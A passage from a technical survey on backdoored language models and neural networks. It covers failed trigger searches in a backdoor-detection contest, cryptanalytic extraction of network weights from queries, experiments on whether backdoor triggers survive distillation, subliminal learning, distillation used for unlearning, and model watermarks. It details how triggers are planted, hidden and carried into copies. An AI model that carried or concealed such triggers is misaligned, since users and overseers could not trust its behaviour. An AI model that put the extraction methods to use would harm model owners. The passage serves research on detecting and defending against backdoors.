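Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the suspect model, and a larger $\alpha$ strengthens whatever the fine-tuning added. If a weight is 0.50 in the base and 0.52 in the suspect, it becomes 0.60 when $\alpha=5$. At one setting, the exaggerated model began to recite the golden ratio without any prompt. They then ran a gradient search for inputs that produce this response and got strings containing "pi", "one" and "digit", which was close, although they had not found the 15 digits. The trigger was also inexact. Jane Street found that it often worked when someone merely mentioned pi.

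The same methods misled them on the large models. For example, they found strings that made Model 1 repeat "ODE", and two checks seemed to confirm that this response was planted: the search could not make one model produce another's supposed response, and it found no reliable trigger in the original DeepSeek-V3. But the real trigger was the Game of Life board. Hughes and colleagues' gradient searches similarly returned jailbreaks instead of planted triggers.

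Kruger was more confident and announced in March that all three large models were solved, but acknowledged that every proposed trigger was wrong after Jane Street published the answers in May. The evidence for Model 1 had looked strong. The model normally refused to say "I hate you" 100 times, but complied if its instructions gave the date as October 2025. Other months of 2025 and October of other years had no effect. The model had only been role-playing in response to its instructions, as many chat models do.

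Kruger had come close to finding the trigger without realizing it. An analysis of Model 1's weights had pointed to dots and the letter O, the two symbols on the Game of Life board, but Kruger discarded them as noise and kept "October", which looked more like a trigger.

Ordinary models are so sensitive to small changes in a prompt that they produce many such false leads. The entrant who summarized the results found that Model 1 wrote a less secure password check after the line "Current year: 2025." This resembles the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, but the greeting "Hello." had the same effect, while "bananas" and the year 2026 did not. Someone who can only query the model is especially likely to be misled, because changes in the output are their only evidence.

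### Do language models make detection obsolete?

Reese and colleagues write in their summary that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Their reasons are that the number of possible inputs is so large and that a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

This claim is too broad, and the perfect scores in TrojAI's own language model round already count against it. Less than two weeks after the report's date, Bullwinkel and colleagues published the Microsoft scanner, which detected most of their fixed-response backdoors without searching all possible inputs. The older image methods may well be obsolete for language models, since neither BAIT nor the scanner is a simple adaptation of them, but detection is feasible when the trigger is a fixed phrase and the response is easy to recognise.

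The statement is more convincing for the triggers it mentions. In blind tests, no scanner has yet reliably found a trigger defined by an idea or a situation. Model 1's trigger was a kind of drawing with countless variants, and three of about 100 people found it. They had the weights and a clean model to compare them with, which the buyer of a closed model would not have.

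## Experiments in recovering a network from its answers

The buyer of a closed model cannot inspect its weights, but for some small networks, an outsider can calculate them from the model's answers. The copy can include behaviour that none of the queries set off, because the recovered formula also applies to inputs that were never tried. Whether the copy includes a trigger depends on whether the queries ever switch the part of the network that detects the trigger.

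### Finding one neuron

A neuron in these networks multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies the ReLU function $R(z)=\max(0,z)$. It is *active* when the sum is positive. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output is linear in its inputs. The space of inputs therefore divides into patches within which the output has a constant slope, and the slope changes only at a boundary where some neuron switches.

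Suppose a copier knows that a network has two inputs and one neuron, but doesn't know its formula:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=5+3R(2x_1-4x_2-6).$$

The copier sets $x_2$ to zero and tries four values of $x_1$. The output is 5 at $x_1=0$ and $x_1=1$, 17 at $x_1=5$, and 23 at $x_1=6$. The first two points lie on a flat line and the last two on a line with slope 6. These lines meet at $x_1=3$, where a query returns 5, as predicted, so the bend is at $x_1=3$.

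The copier then takes a small step of size $h$ from this point in a direction $d$, both forwards and backwards, and calculates how sharply the output bends:

$$\frac{f(x+hd)+f(x-hd)-2f(x)}{h}.$$

With $h=0.1$, the result is 6 for steps in $x_1$ and 12 for steps in $x_2$, so the weight on $x_2$ is twice as large. Increasing both inputs together gives 6. It would have given 18 if the weights had the same sign, so the signs are opposite. The neuron must therefore switch along the line $x_1-2x_2-3=0$. The output is flat where $x_1$ is small, so the neuron is active on the other side, and the copier can write

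$$\hat f(x_1,x_2)=5+6R(x_1-2x_2-3).$$

These weights differ from the original's, but the two formulas agree on every input. The copier used 11 queries, none with an input above 6, but the copy still matches the original when $x_1$ is a million.

### From one neuron to many layers

Each neuron in a network's first layer has its own straight boundary. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a line through the input space, followed far enough in both directions, crosses each boundary once unless it runs parallel to that boundary. A copier who can submit any numbers can therefore find all the neurons in that layer.

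The boundaries of deeper neurons, in terms of the network's inputs, bend wherever an earlier neuron switches. Once the copier has recovered the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input. The second layer's boundaries are straight in terms of those outputs, so the copier recovers that layer in the same way and continues to the end of the network.

The copier also has to work out which side of its boundary each neuron is active on. This was obvious in the example, but in a larger network other neurons contribute to the output on both sides. If the layers don't get wider, the copier can change one neuron's sum while holding the other neurons in its layer fixed. Pushing the sum below zero then leaves the output unchanged, and pushing it above zero usually changes it. For networks in general, Canales-Martínez and others presented a polynomial-time method in 2024 that moves the input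 slightly to either side of the boundary and compares how much the scores change.

The layer-by-layer approach comes from *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020), which treats copying a network as a form of codebreaking. Cipher designers try to prevent anyone from working out the key by choosing inputs and studying the outputs. It would be surprising if neural networks resisted this kind of attack, since they aren't designed to.

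Their attack recovered a network with 128 hidden neurons and about 100,000 weights in under an hour, using 3 million queries. They calculated that the copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000004 on any input in the network's normal range. The corresponding limit was about 34 for a copy of the same kind of network made with the earlier method of Jagielski and others. Yet for networks of this size, that method had produced copies that agreed with the original on 99.98% of test images, so a copy can have very high fidelity and still be badly wrong on some inputs.

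The 2020 attack assumes that the copier knows the number of layers and the width of each. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The copier guesses that a layer has one neuron, then two, and so on. At each guess, they try to raise and lower one neuron's sum while holding the others fixed. If the guess is too low, the copier has missed some neurons and can't hold them fixed, so the output changes in both directions. At the correct width, the output stays the same in one direction.

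On a network with 40 inputs and hidden layers of 20, 10 and 10 neurons, this took about 280,000 queries, no more than the same team needed when it knew the architecture. So keeping the architecture secret offers little protection to networks of this kind. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter to every part of an image. The positions of the zeros among the recovered weights reveal the filter's size and how it moves across the image.

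### When the copier sees only the label

The methods described so far use the network's scores. In 2019, Jagielski and others acknowledged that an owner could defeat their attack by returning only the label. Later methods work with labels alone.

Suppose the loan classifier is a ReLU network that returns only "approve" or "reject". The copier takes one approved application and one rejected one and repeatedly halves the distance between them to find a point where the decision changes. Such points form a surface, the *decision boundary*, which is flat within each patch and bends where a neuron switches. The copier follows the surface to a bend and measures the surface's direction on both sides. This gives partial information about one neuron, and enough bends from the same neuron determine its weights.

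Chen and others published an attack of this kind in 2024, but its running time grew exponentially. At the Eurocrypt conference in 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and others presented a method that they said runs in time polynomial in the number of neurons and layers.

### Neurons that almost never switch

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) disputes that claim. The Eurocrypt method has to find bends for every neuron, but some neurons rarely produce one. If a neuron is active on a share $p$ of random inputs, two random inputs put it in different states with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is 50% for a neuron active half the time, but only about two in a million for one active on one input in a million. When the researchers collected a million bends from trained networks, each neuron's share was roughly proportional to this probability.

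The researchers call a neuron *dead* if it is active on at most a tiny share $\varepsilon$ of inputs from a stated distribution, and *persistent* if it is inactive on at most that share. A copier with far fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ queries will probably never see such a neuron switch. They trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per layer on pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing. The probability that a layer's most extreme neurons would switch fell roughly exponentially with depth, so the number of queries needed to see every neuron switch rises exponentially. Queries cannot locate the boundary of a neuron that never switches on any input.

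This is possible only beyond the first layer. A copier can send any number to a first-layer neuron, but a deeper neuron receives the outputs of other neurons, which are never negative and may vary little.

Leaving out a dead neuron does almost no harm, because its output is nearly always zero. A persistent neuron keeps contributing to the next layer, so a copier who leaves it out gets the next layer's weights wrong. In the experiments, collecting more bends reduced this error only up to a point. The error was smaller in wider networks, but the copier can't control the width.

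Ito and colleagues solve the problem by using the fact that the ReLU function does nothing to a neuron that is always active. Suppose a persistent neuron outputs $u=R(x+10)$, where $x$ is almost always between −5 and 5, and a neuron in the next layer computes $R(2u+v-25)$, where $v$ comes from elsewhere. As long as the persistent neuron is active, $u$ is simply $x+10$, so the next neuron computes

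$$R(2x+v-5).$$

The copier can find this neuron's boundary and learn how it depends on $x$ without seeing the persistent neuron switch. They can't recover the 10 and the −25 separately, but the copy works without them as long as the persistent neuron stays active. If $x$ fell to −12, the persistent neuron would switch off and, with $v=30$, the next neuron would output 5 in the original and 1 in the copy.

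When a layer has several persistent neurons, the copier can recover only combinations of their weights, but these are enough for the copy to work. The researchers tested this on layers with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons and recovered the combinations almost exactly.

The copy treats persistent neurons as always on and dead neurons as always off. If there are $n$ persistent neurons and $m$ dead ones, and the copier has recovered everything else exactly, the copy gives the right answer on a random input with probability at least

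$$1-(n+m)\varepsilon.$$

With 30 such neurons and $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion, the copy is wrong on at most three random inputs in 100 million.

How common persistent neurons are depends on the network. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and others had remarked that they are rare. Ito, Miura and Todo later found none in smaller networks, which they recovered completely from labels except for dead and almost dead neurons (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, 2026). Their main improvement is a way to tell on which side a neuron is active without further queries. On a network with five hidden layers, given 50 bends per neuron and exact values for everything else, their method identified the correct side for 506 of 510 neurons, compared with 337 for the Eurocrypt method.

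| Attack | Copier sees | Hidden layers | Weights | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Scores | 1 of 128 neurons | 100,480 | 3 million | Outputs differ by at most $4\times10^{-8}$ |
| Shen and colleagues, architecture unknown | Scores | 2 of 64 | 55,050 | 8.4 million | Outputs differ by at most $1.3\times10^{-8}$ |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels | 4 of 16 | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% and 100% agreement |
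| Ito and colleagues | Labels | 6 of 16 | 14,090 | 106 billion | 99.9% and 99.7% agreement |

(The paired figures are for networks trained on digits and on clothing. The weights include the constants.)

Copying a network takes far more queries when the attacker sees only labels. At a thousand queries a second, the smaller label-only attack would take about two months and the larger one more than three years.

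The agreement figures come from 100,000 inputs of random noise and are a weak test for missing neurons. The attack didn't recover three dead or almost dead neurons in the six-layer digit network, yet the copy agreed with the original 99.9% of the time. The four-layer digit network had no such neurons, but its copy agreed less often, presumably because of numerical errors.

### What happens to a trigger

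A trigger detector can be a dead neuron in this sense. Suppose the loan classifier checks for its secret code with a circuit like the password networks from the counting proofs, whose last neuron is active only when all eight digits are right. With random reference numbers, that neuron is active once in 100 million applications. Using fractional digits doesn't help the copier. If each digit can be any number from 0 to 10 and the code contains no zeros, the neuron is active on about one input in 16 billion, because the distances between the submitted digits and the secret ones must add up to less than 1.

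The copier would class this neuron as dead and leave it out. The neurons that check individual digits switch much more often, but they affect the output only through this final neuron, so their switching produces no bend while it is off. The copy would therefore lack the whole detector and apply the sensible rule without the code. A detector that stays on until the trigger switches it off would also be lost, because the copy would treat it as always on.

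This conclusion is an inference from the method, which was tested on ordinary networks. The conclusion doesn't contradict the method's probability bound, which covers only random inputs.

Recovering the loan classifier's network from labels would also be a poor way to find the code. Trying every code takes at most 100 million queries, about a fiftieth of the number used in the smaller label-only attack.

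Copying the network would preserve other triggers. If the supplier had made the classifier approve any loan above \$10 million, a single first-layer neuron would be enough to detect the trigger. Ordinary applicants might never ask for that much, but a copier who can enter any amount would find the neuron's boundary. The copy would then contain the backdoor, and the copier could discover it by reading the weights. A backdoor learned from poisoned data may also depend on neurons that contribute to ordinary answers, and copying those neurons exactly would copy the backdoor too.

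### Copying by training

Most copiers train a new network on the model's answers instead of calculating its weights. In 2019, Jagielski and colleagues measured how well this worked on two sets of small photographs, one showing house numbers and the other (CIFAR-10) showing animals and vehicles. The copier had the original's training images without their labels and could use the original to label some of them. Ordinary training used only the labelled images, while a method called MixMatch also used the rest by estimating their labels.

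| Images | Training method | Accuracy / fidelity, 250 queries | Accuracy / fidelity, 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Ordinary | 79.3% / 79.5% | 94.3% / 94.7% |
| House numbers | MixMatch | 95.8% / 96.4% | 97.1% / 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 53.4% / 53.6% | 86.5% / 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 88.0% / 88.8% | 93.3% / 94.0% |

The original networks were 97.4% accurate on house numbers and 95.8% on CIFAR-10. MixMatch did better with 250 queries than ordinary training did with 4,000. A few hundred answers were enough for a useful copy in 2019, and newer training methods would probably do better.

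High fidelity is harder to reach this way, because many different networks fit the same answers. In another experiment, on the clothing pictures, the copier had the original's exact training data, its starting weights and the order in which it saw the examples, so training differed only through tiny variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic. The copies still agreed with the original on just 93.7% of test images, 73.6% of images altered to fool the original and 65.7% of random noise images.

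Training can copy a hidden trigger only if an answer shows the hidden behaviour or other answers contain some trace of it. Recovering the weights doesn't require such an answer, but the queries have to make the relevant neurons switch. Both methods fail if an exact, separate detector recognises the trigger.

### How far this reaches

All of these weight-recovery attacks require very precise arithmetic. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) notes that the attacks typically depend on 64-bit numbers and have worked only on fairly small or simple networks. Large models often use 16-bit numbers. Between 8 and 16, these are about 0.008 apart, so rounding can erase a smaller change in the output. In the same range, 64-bit numbers are less than a hundred-trillionth apart. The copier also has to submit inputs with this precision, but a service that accepts ordinary image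 files allows only 256 levels per colour.

Small errors also build up from layer to layer. Ito and colleagues call both the Eurocrypt attack and their own 2025 method entirely theoretical, because both methods assume that the copier can locate bends without error. Their 2026 attack handled real numerical errors, but only in networks with 16 neurons per layer.

No published attack appears to have recovered all the weights of a large language model from its answers, although researchers have recovered the last layer of a commercial one. The largest network in the table of attacks has about 100,000 weights, while the smallest model in the Microsoft scanner study has 270 million. Language models also take tokens as input, so an outsider can't change an input by a tiny amount. These attacks also require the output to be linear in patches, which a language model's output isn't, because its attention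 heads multiply quantities that both depend on the input.

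## Experiments in distillation: does the trigger pass to the copy?

People copy a large language model by training a student model on its text or its logits. Researchers test whether a hidden trigger survives this copying by planting a backdoor in a teacher model, distilling the teacher into a student using prompts that lack the trigger, and trying the trigger on the student.

### Rare triggers

For *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, four researchers at ETH Zurich took six Llama 2 models in which other people had planted backdoors. A trigger made each model comply with harmful requests. One trigger was an invented word, and another was the line "Current year: 2024", modelled on *Sleeper Agents*. The team distilled each of these teachers into a clean Llama 2 student using Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 everyday instructions that rarely contain any of the triggers' words. They gave every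 student 300 harmful requests, with and without the trigger.

The triggers worked on 10% to 93% of requests in the teachers and on fewer than 6% in the students. In three students, harmful answers were no more common with the trigger than without it, and in the other three the trigger added at most three percentage points. Five of the teachers had fairly weak backdoors, with success rates below 40%, so the best evidence comes from the sixth, where the trigger worked on 93% of requests in the teacher and 2% in the student.

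The Zurich team trained these students to match the teachers' logits, although Mansurov and colleagues later described the experiment as sequence distillation. Using logits makes the result stronger, because they can reveal a slight tendency towards the hidden behaviour that never appears in the text.

In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) got the same result with three newer model families. Their trigger was the letters "tq", which made the teacher refuse an ordinary request with a fixed sentence. The students learned from both text and logits. When none of the 3,000 training prompts contained "tq", the students gave that refusal at most 0.4 percentage points more often after "tq" than after six other two-letter strings.

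### Triggers made of common words

A trigger can also consist of several words that are each common but rarely occur together. The Zurich team planted such a trigger in Llama 3.1 8B and distilled that model into Llama 3.2 3B, again on Alpaca. The student complied with 24% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and 2% of those that didn't. When the hidden behaviour was answering in French, the rates were 63% with the trigger and 2% without it. With other training prompts, the trigger's success rate on harmful requests reached 60%.

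These triggers pass because the teacher has learned them inexactly. Each trigger word slightly raises the probability of the hidden behaviour, usually too little to change the teacher's answer but enough to change its logits. The student learns the effect of each word separately, and the effects add up when all the words appear together.

The loan classifier would have the same weakness if its approval score rose a little with each correct digit of the code. One ordinary application in ten matches any given digit by chance, so a copy trained on the scores could learn the effect of each of the eight digits even though no application contained the whole code.

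The researchers tested this explanation by removing every Alpaca prompt that contained any of the trigger's words and gradually putting those prompts back. The more they restored, the better the trigger worked in the student. All the trigger words occurred together in 128 Alpaca prompts, but most of the effect came from prompts that contained only one of the words. A backdoor also passed strongly through a different set of prompts, in which its trigger words never occurred together.

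In some of the apparent successes, the student also complied with harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so these are not really backdoors. A Qwen student complied with 63% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45% without it. A Mistral student, distilled from Llama 2, complied with 21% either way, so it had become less safe in general without learning the trigger. The results are clearer when the trigger is meant to make the model answer in French. In three further pairs of models, students answered in French 50% to 69% of the time with the trigger and at most 3.3% of the time without it.

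### Text against logits

In October 2026, Mansurov and colleagues compared distillation from text with distillation from logits. They planted refusal backdoors in two teachers, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, and distilled each into a student of the same size and a smaller one. The teachers either answered ordinary questions or continued lists of numbers, and the students trained on either the text or the logits. Each of these four channels had 3,000 examples.

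They also tested whether students picked up knowledge of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, from teachers trained on it. The table shows averages over the four students.

| What the student learned from | Refusals, common-word trigger | Refusals, average of four triggers | GPQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 0.8% | 2.2% | 26.3% |
| Number lists, text | 1.1% | 2.1% | 29.4% |
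| Number lists, logits | 5.0% | 9.9% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary answers, text | 1.1% | 1.3% | 31.1% |
| Ordinary answers, logits | 57.5% | 31.0% | 31.1% |

The teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered prompts, but students trained only on their text refused about as rarely as models that had not been distilled. Students trained on logits from ordinary answers learned the common-word trigger well, refusing between 19% and 85.5% of triggered prompts.

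The difference is partly one of quantity. Suppose the teacher gives token $k$ the probability $q_k$ at some position, the student gives it $p_k$, and the teacher draws its text directly from its own probabilities. The student's average training loss on the text is then the same as its loss on the logits:

$$\mathbb E_{k\sim q}\big[-\log p_k\big]=-\sum_k q_k\log p_k.$$

But text is a noisy sample of the teacher's probabilities. Suppose one of the trigger's words raises the chance that an answer begins with a refusal from 0.1% to 1%. Logits give the student the higher figure for every prompt containing that word, whereas text gives it about one refusal per 100 such prompts. A small text dataset may contain none of these refusals, but a large enough one should carry the same trace as the logits.

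Rare triggers also passed through logits in this experiment, which seems to contradict the earlier results. The other three triggers were an invented word and two five-digit numbers, and the Gemma-4B student refused 42% to 46% of prompts that contained them.

One likely reason is that the backdoors had changed the teachers' behaviour on clean prompts. The Qwen teachers refused 4% to 5.5% of clean prompts, compared with 0.5% for the original model. They also gave each token of the planted refusal sentence, once the earlier tokens were in place, a typical probability of 76% on clean prompts. In the original model the figure was below 1%. (Mansurov's team measured the original on triggered prompts, but the triggers should mean nothing to it.)

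The students may also have learned something broader than the trigger. Some responded that they could not write a database query containing the invented word because the word was not valid, or that a five-digit number might be a mistyped year. This looks like a tendency to refuse prompts that contain something odd. The comparison was only between prompts with and without the trigger, so it can't separate that tendency from a response to the trigger itself. Sumit's team did try other odd strings, and some of their Qwen teachers refused 99% of prompts ending in "tq" and 99% of prompts ending in another two-letter string.

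The two groups also counted refusals differently. Sumit and colleagues counted only answers that began with the planted sentence, while Mansurov and colleagues had another language model judge the answers. Mansurov's student models always refused in their own words, so a search for the exact sentence found nothing, even in the student that refused 85.5% of triggered prompts. The zero in Sumit's experiment therefore doesn't rule out paraphrased refusals.

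### Did the benchmark knowledge pass?

Mansurov and colleagues conclude that distillation is selective, but the GPQA scores in the table are only weak evidence that knowledge passes where backdoors don't, even through lists of numbers. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%, and the models started at 24% to 29%. It has only 198 questions, so a score near 28% has a standard error of about three percentage points. The team also trained each student only once.

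A control experiment weakens the case further. The team also distilled the smallest Qwen student from a teacher that had never trained on GPQA. Number lists from this teacher raised the student's score from 26.3% to 28.3%, while lists from the GPQA-trained teacher raised it to 29.8%, a difference of three questions. With ordinary text the difference was ten questions, which is still too small to be conclusive from a single run.

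ARC-Challenge, a larger test of school science, gives better evidence. After training on number lists, the same Qwen student scored 56.3% when its teacher had been trained on ARC and 47.4% when it had not, a gap of about 100 questions. But the Gemma students' scores hardly changed, perhaps because the Gemma models already did well on ARC. The Qwen student may also have become better at multiple-choice questions in general, without learning science facts.

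In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) ran a more convincing test of whether an ability can pass through unrelated text. They trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words and had it answer 11,000 general instructions, from which they removed anything about counting letters or spelling. A student trained on those answers improved its letter-counting score from 27% to 44%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, stayed at 27%. The test had 3,300 questions, and the scores are averages over three training runs.

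### Subliminal learning

The ability to count letters passed through text that never mentions it. This is an example of *subliminal learning*, an effect that Alex Cloud and others reported in 2025. In the main experiment, as described by Blank, Bhatia and colleagues in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a teacher model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that human readers and AI judges find little or no trace of the preference in the training data from such experiments.

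Blank and colleagues studied how this works in open models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the model's activations, and the average shift over many number prompts is

$$v=\mathbb E_x\big[h(\text{cat instruction},x)-h(\text{neutral instruction},x)\big],$$

where $h$ is the model's activation and $x$ is a number prompt. The shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student that learns to write the same numbers develops a similar shift, which then also affects its answers about animals.

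When the team removed $v$ from the teacher's activations as the teacher wrote the numbers, students trained on those numbers hardly picked up the preference. When the team added $v$ to the activations of a model with no cat instruction, students trained on that model's numbers acquired the preference. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the corresponding shift never made the model name the animal, and students didn't acquire those preferences.

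This helps explain why the teacher and student usually need the same base model. The same idea changes different models' numbers in different ways. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a model from another family on the letter-counting teacher's answers, it improved no more than its control. The common-word trigger for French did pass from Llama 2 to Mistral, but the student's training data included the trigger's words along with the teacher's scores for French, so the transfer didn't depend on model-specific changes.

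It also explains why a broad preference leaves traces that a rare trigger may not. The owl instruction is present for every number the teacher writes, so its effect is spread over the whole dataset. A backdoor that follows the two-case rule exactly has no effect on clean prompts, so the student can't learn it from the teacher's answers to them.

Researchers can sometimes find the traces in ordinary text. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, studied datasets that passed on a bias even after filtering removed every explicit reference to it. They compared the answers in these datasets with clean reference answers and identified the topic from the difference in meaning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.83 when they knew which model had written the answers and 0.46 when they didn't.

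Subliminal learning is common but unreliable. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in eight further tasks. But Nief, Fu and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026) found that it depends on *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. In one experiment, a student named wolves in 9% of its answers about favourite animals before training. After training, it did so in 50% of answers if the test used the same background instruction as the training, and in 13% to 20% if the instruction was different or missing.

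Mansurov and colleagues failed to pass a backdoor to their students through the text of number lists, but this is weak evidence that it can't happen. They trained all the students' weights and used only 3,000 examples, whereas experiments in subliminal learning usually use tens of thousands, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

### A backdoor in a list of numbers

Dubiński and colleagues showed that a trigger can pass from a teacher model to students trained on its outputs. They trained the teacher to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, which contained no names or French. Students trained on its logits for 90,000 of these lists answered in French 23.5% of the time when a prompt contained a woman's name, and never when it contained a man's name or no name. The rate ranged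 from 15% to 39% across the three students. They also responded to women's names that the teacher had not seen in training.

Training on text alone also worked, but it took far more examples. A student trained on 4.5 million lists first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples. It reached 17% at its best and 8.5% at the end of training. As the equation for the two losses suggests, a trace that can be learned quickly from logits can also be learned from enough text.

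The result depends heavily on the training method. The main experiment trained corrections only to the attention layers of both models. When the team instead trained corrections of the same rank on all layers, students answered in French at most 1% of the time. The team doesn't know why transfer is strong in some settings and weak in others.

This backdoor also differs from a secret code because its trigger is a whole category of common words, and because planting it changed the teacher's number lists even though they contained no names. In preparing the 90,000 lists, the team compared how probable each was under the teacher and under the original model, and kept the half most characteristic of the teacher. This selection would be impossible if the two models had identical probabilities on clean prompts.

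### When a trigger can pass

These experiments fit the rule that, when no training prompt contains the full trigger, a backdoor can pass to the copy only if planting it changed the teacher's outputs on those prompts in a way the copier can see. Otherwise the copier receives the same data it would get from a clean teacher, as with the signature backdoor by Goldwasser and others.

A backdoor that changes the teacher's outputs won't necessarily pass to the student. The student also needs enough examples, and if these are unrelated to the trigger and the behaviour, it probably needs to share the teacher's base model. The six Llama 2 teachers may well have differed slightly from clean models on ordinary prompts, but their students learned almost nothing of the backdoors.

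Whether a trigger passes to the copy depends less on how rare it is than on how exact it must be. A rare code that has no effect unless it is complete will not pass. A combination of words may be just as rare, but it can pass if each word has a small effect on its own. Someone who has only the backdoored teacher can't easily tell which kind of trigger it contains, because measuring small effects requires comparing the teacher with the clean original.

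### Distillation as cleaning

If a copy loses behaviour that its training data don't reveal, developers can use distillation to remove that behaviour. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested this on unwanted abilities. Developers can train a model to suppress such an ability, a process called *unlearning*, but a little further training usually brings it back.

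Lee and colleagues trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean and then used several methods to suppress its Korean. They distilled the suppressed model into a new one with random initial weights. When they trained both on Korean again, the distilled model relearned it much more slowly than the suppressed model, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean.

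Another of their experiments shows why the student's starting weights matter. They trained two students to match the outputs of a teacher model that knew no Korean. One student started from random weights and the other from a model that knew Korean. Both came to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly, but the one that had known Korean relearned it quickly, because its weights had kept the ability even though its outputs no longer showed it.

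Starting from random weights takes a lot of compute, so the team also tried adding noise to the suppressed model's weights and then repairing the damage by distillation. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as a new model trained on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much compute.

These experiments concern abilities that the developer knew about and had suppressed. If a backdoor is unknown, the developer doesn't know which trigger to keep out of the prompts. Sumit and colleagues put "tq" at the end of 150 of their 3,000 prompts, and the students then refused 95% to 97% of prompts that ended in "tq".

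Students sometimes learned the backdoor without a teacher. The same researchers trained other students on the same prompts with human-written answers, plus the planted refusal after each of the 150 triggers. The Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well from these data alone, but the smaller Qwen student refused only about 10% of triggered prompts. A developer who checks the teacher but lets outsiders contribute training examples could still end up with a backdoored student.

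The student's trigger can also differ from the teacher's. The Gemma teachers trained with "tq" at the end of a prompt also refused 44% to 89% of prompts with "tq" in the middle. Their students refused 10% to 14% of those, but still refused 85% to 88% of prompts with "tq" at the end. A tester who tried the trigger only in the middle could wrongly conclude that distillation had largely removed the backdoor.

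### Watermarks that a copy should keep

Some owners plant a trigger in their own model as a *watermark*. If a suspected copy gives the secret response to the trigger, the owner has evidence of copying, which is useful to companies whose rivals try to copy their models at scale. But such a watermark is a backdoor, and distillation is likely to remove a rare, exact one, as it would remove the signature checker proposed by Ngo and others.

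In 2021 Hengrui Jia and others proposed *entangled watermarks* to solve this problem for classifiers. They trained the model to use the same internal features for watermarked and ordinary inputs, so that a copy that learned the ordinary task would tend to learn the watermark too.

Newer methods for language models often use no trigger and instead put a faint mark in every answer. In a common version, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the division changes after each short run of text. The owner makes the model choose green tokens slightly more often. A student model trained on its answers learns a weaker version of this preference.

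Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, describe how to test for it. The owner gives the suspect $n$ pieces of text and measures the share $g$ of next tokens that are green. Let $\gamma$ be the share of the vocabulary that is green. If the suspect did not learn from the owner's model, the probability of a share as high as $g$ is at most

$$e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}.$$

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the suspect model chooses green tokens 52% of the time. Over 1,000 tokens, the probability that an unmarked model would choose green at least that often is at most 45%, so the result is weak evidence. Over 10,000 tokens, the bound falls to 0.03%, which makes the evidence strong. The owner can combine weak evidence from thousands of tokens because the mark doesn't depend on a rare input.

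A stronger mark is easier to detect but makes the teacher's answers worse. Xu and colleagues reduce this damage by using a stand-in for the unknown student to estimate which green tokens a student is most likely to learn. In a test on school mathematics, their method lowered the bound from 9% to 1%, with the teacher equally accurate under both methods.

Other experiments confirm that such marks survive copying. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3-8B on 40,000 texts from each of two watermarked models. Their detector recognised 79% and 81% of the students' texts, and wrongly flagged about 1% of texts from students of unmarked models. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that three different text watermarks passed to students. However, *Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) points out that rewording the answers before training can remove these marks, and proposes marking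 how a model interacts with its users instead of which words it chooses.

*Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) describes a method that marks a model's answers only in a chosen domain, such as French. A copy trained on varied conversations would probably pick up the mark, but a copy trained only on English answers could fail to pick up a mark limited to French.

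## Evidence from deployed systems

Owners of commercial language models have reported copying that used many millions of queries, but outsiders can check little of this. There is even less evidence about triggers. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a malicious trigger in a widely used language model. The best-documented hidden behaviours in deployed systems come from a Linux software package and from diesel cars.

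### The last layer of a commercial model

In March 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, which describes how they recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, through the public interface. The queries cost less than \$20.

The last layer turns a list of $d$ internal numbers, $h$, into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

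$$z=Wh.$$

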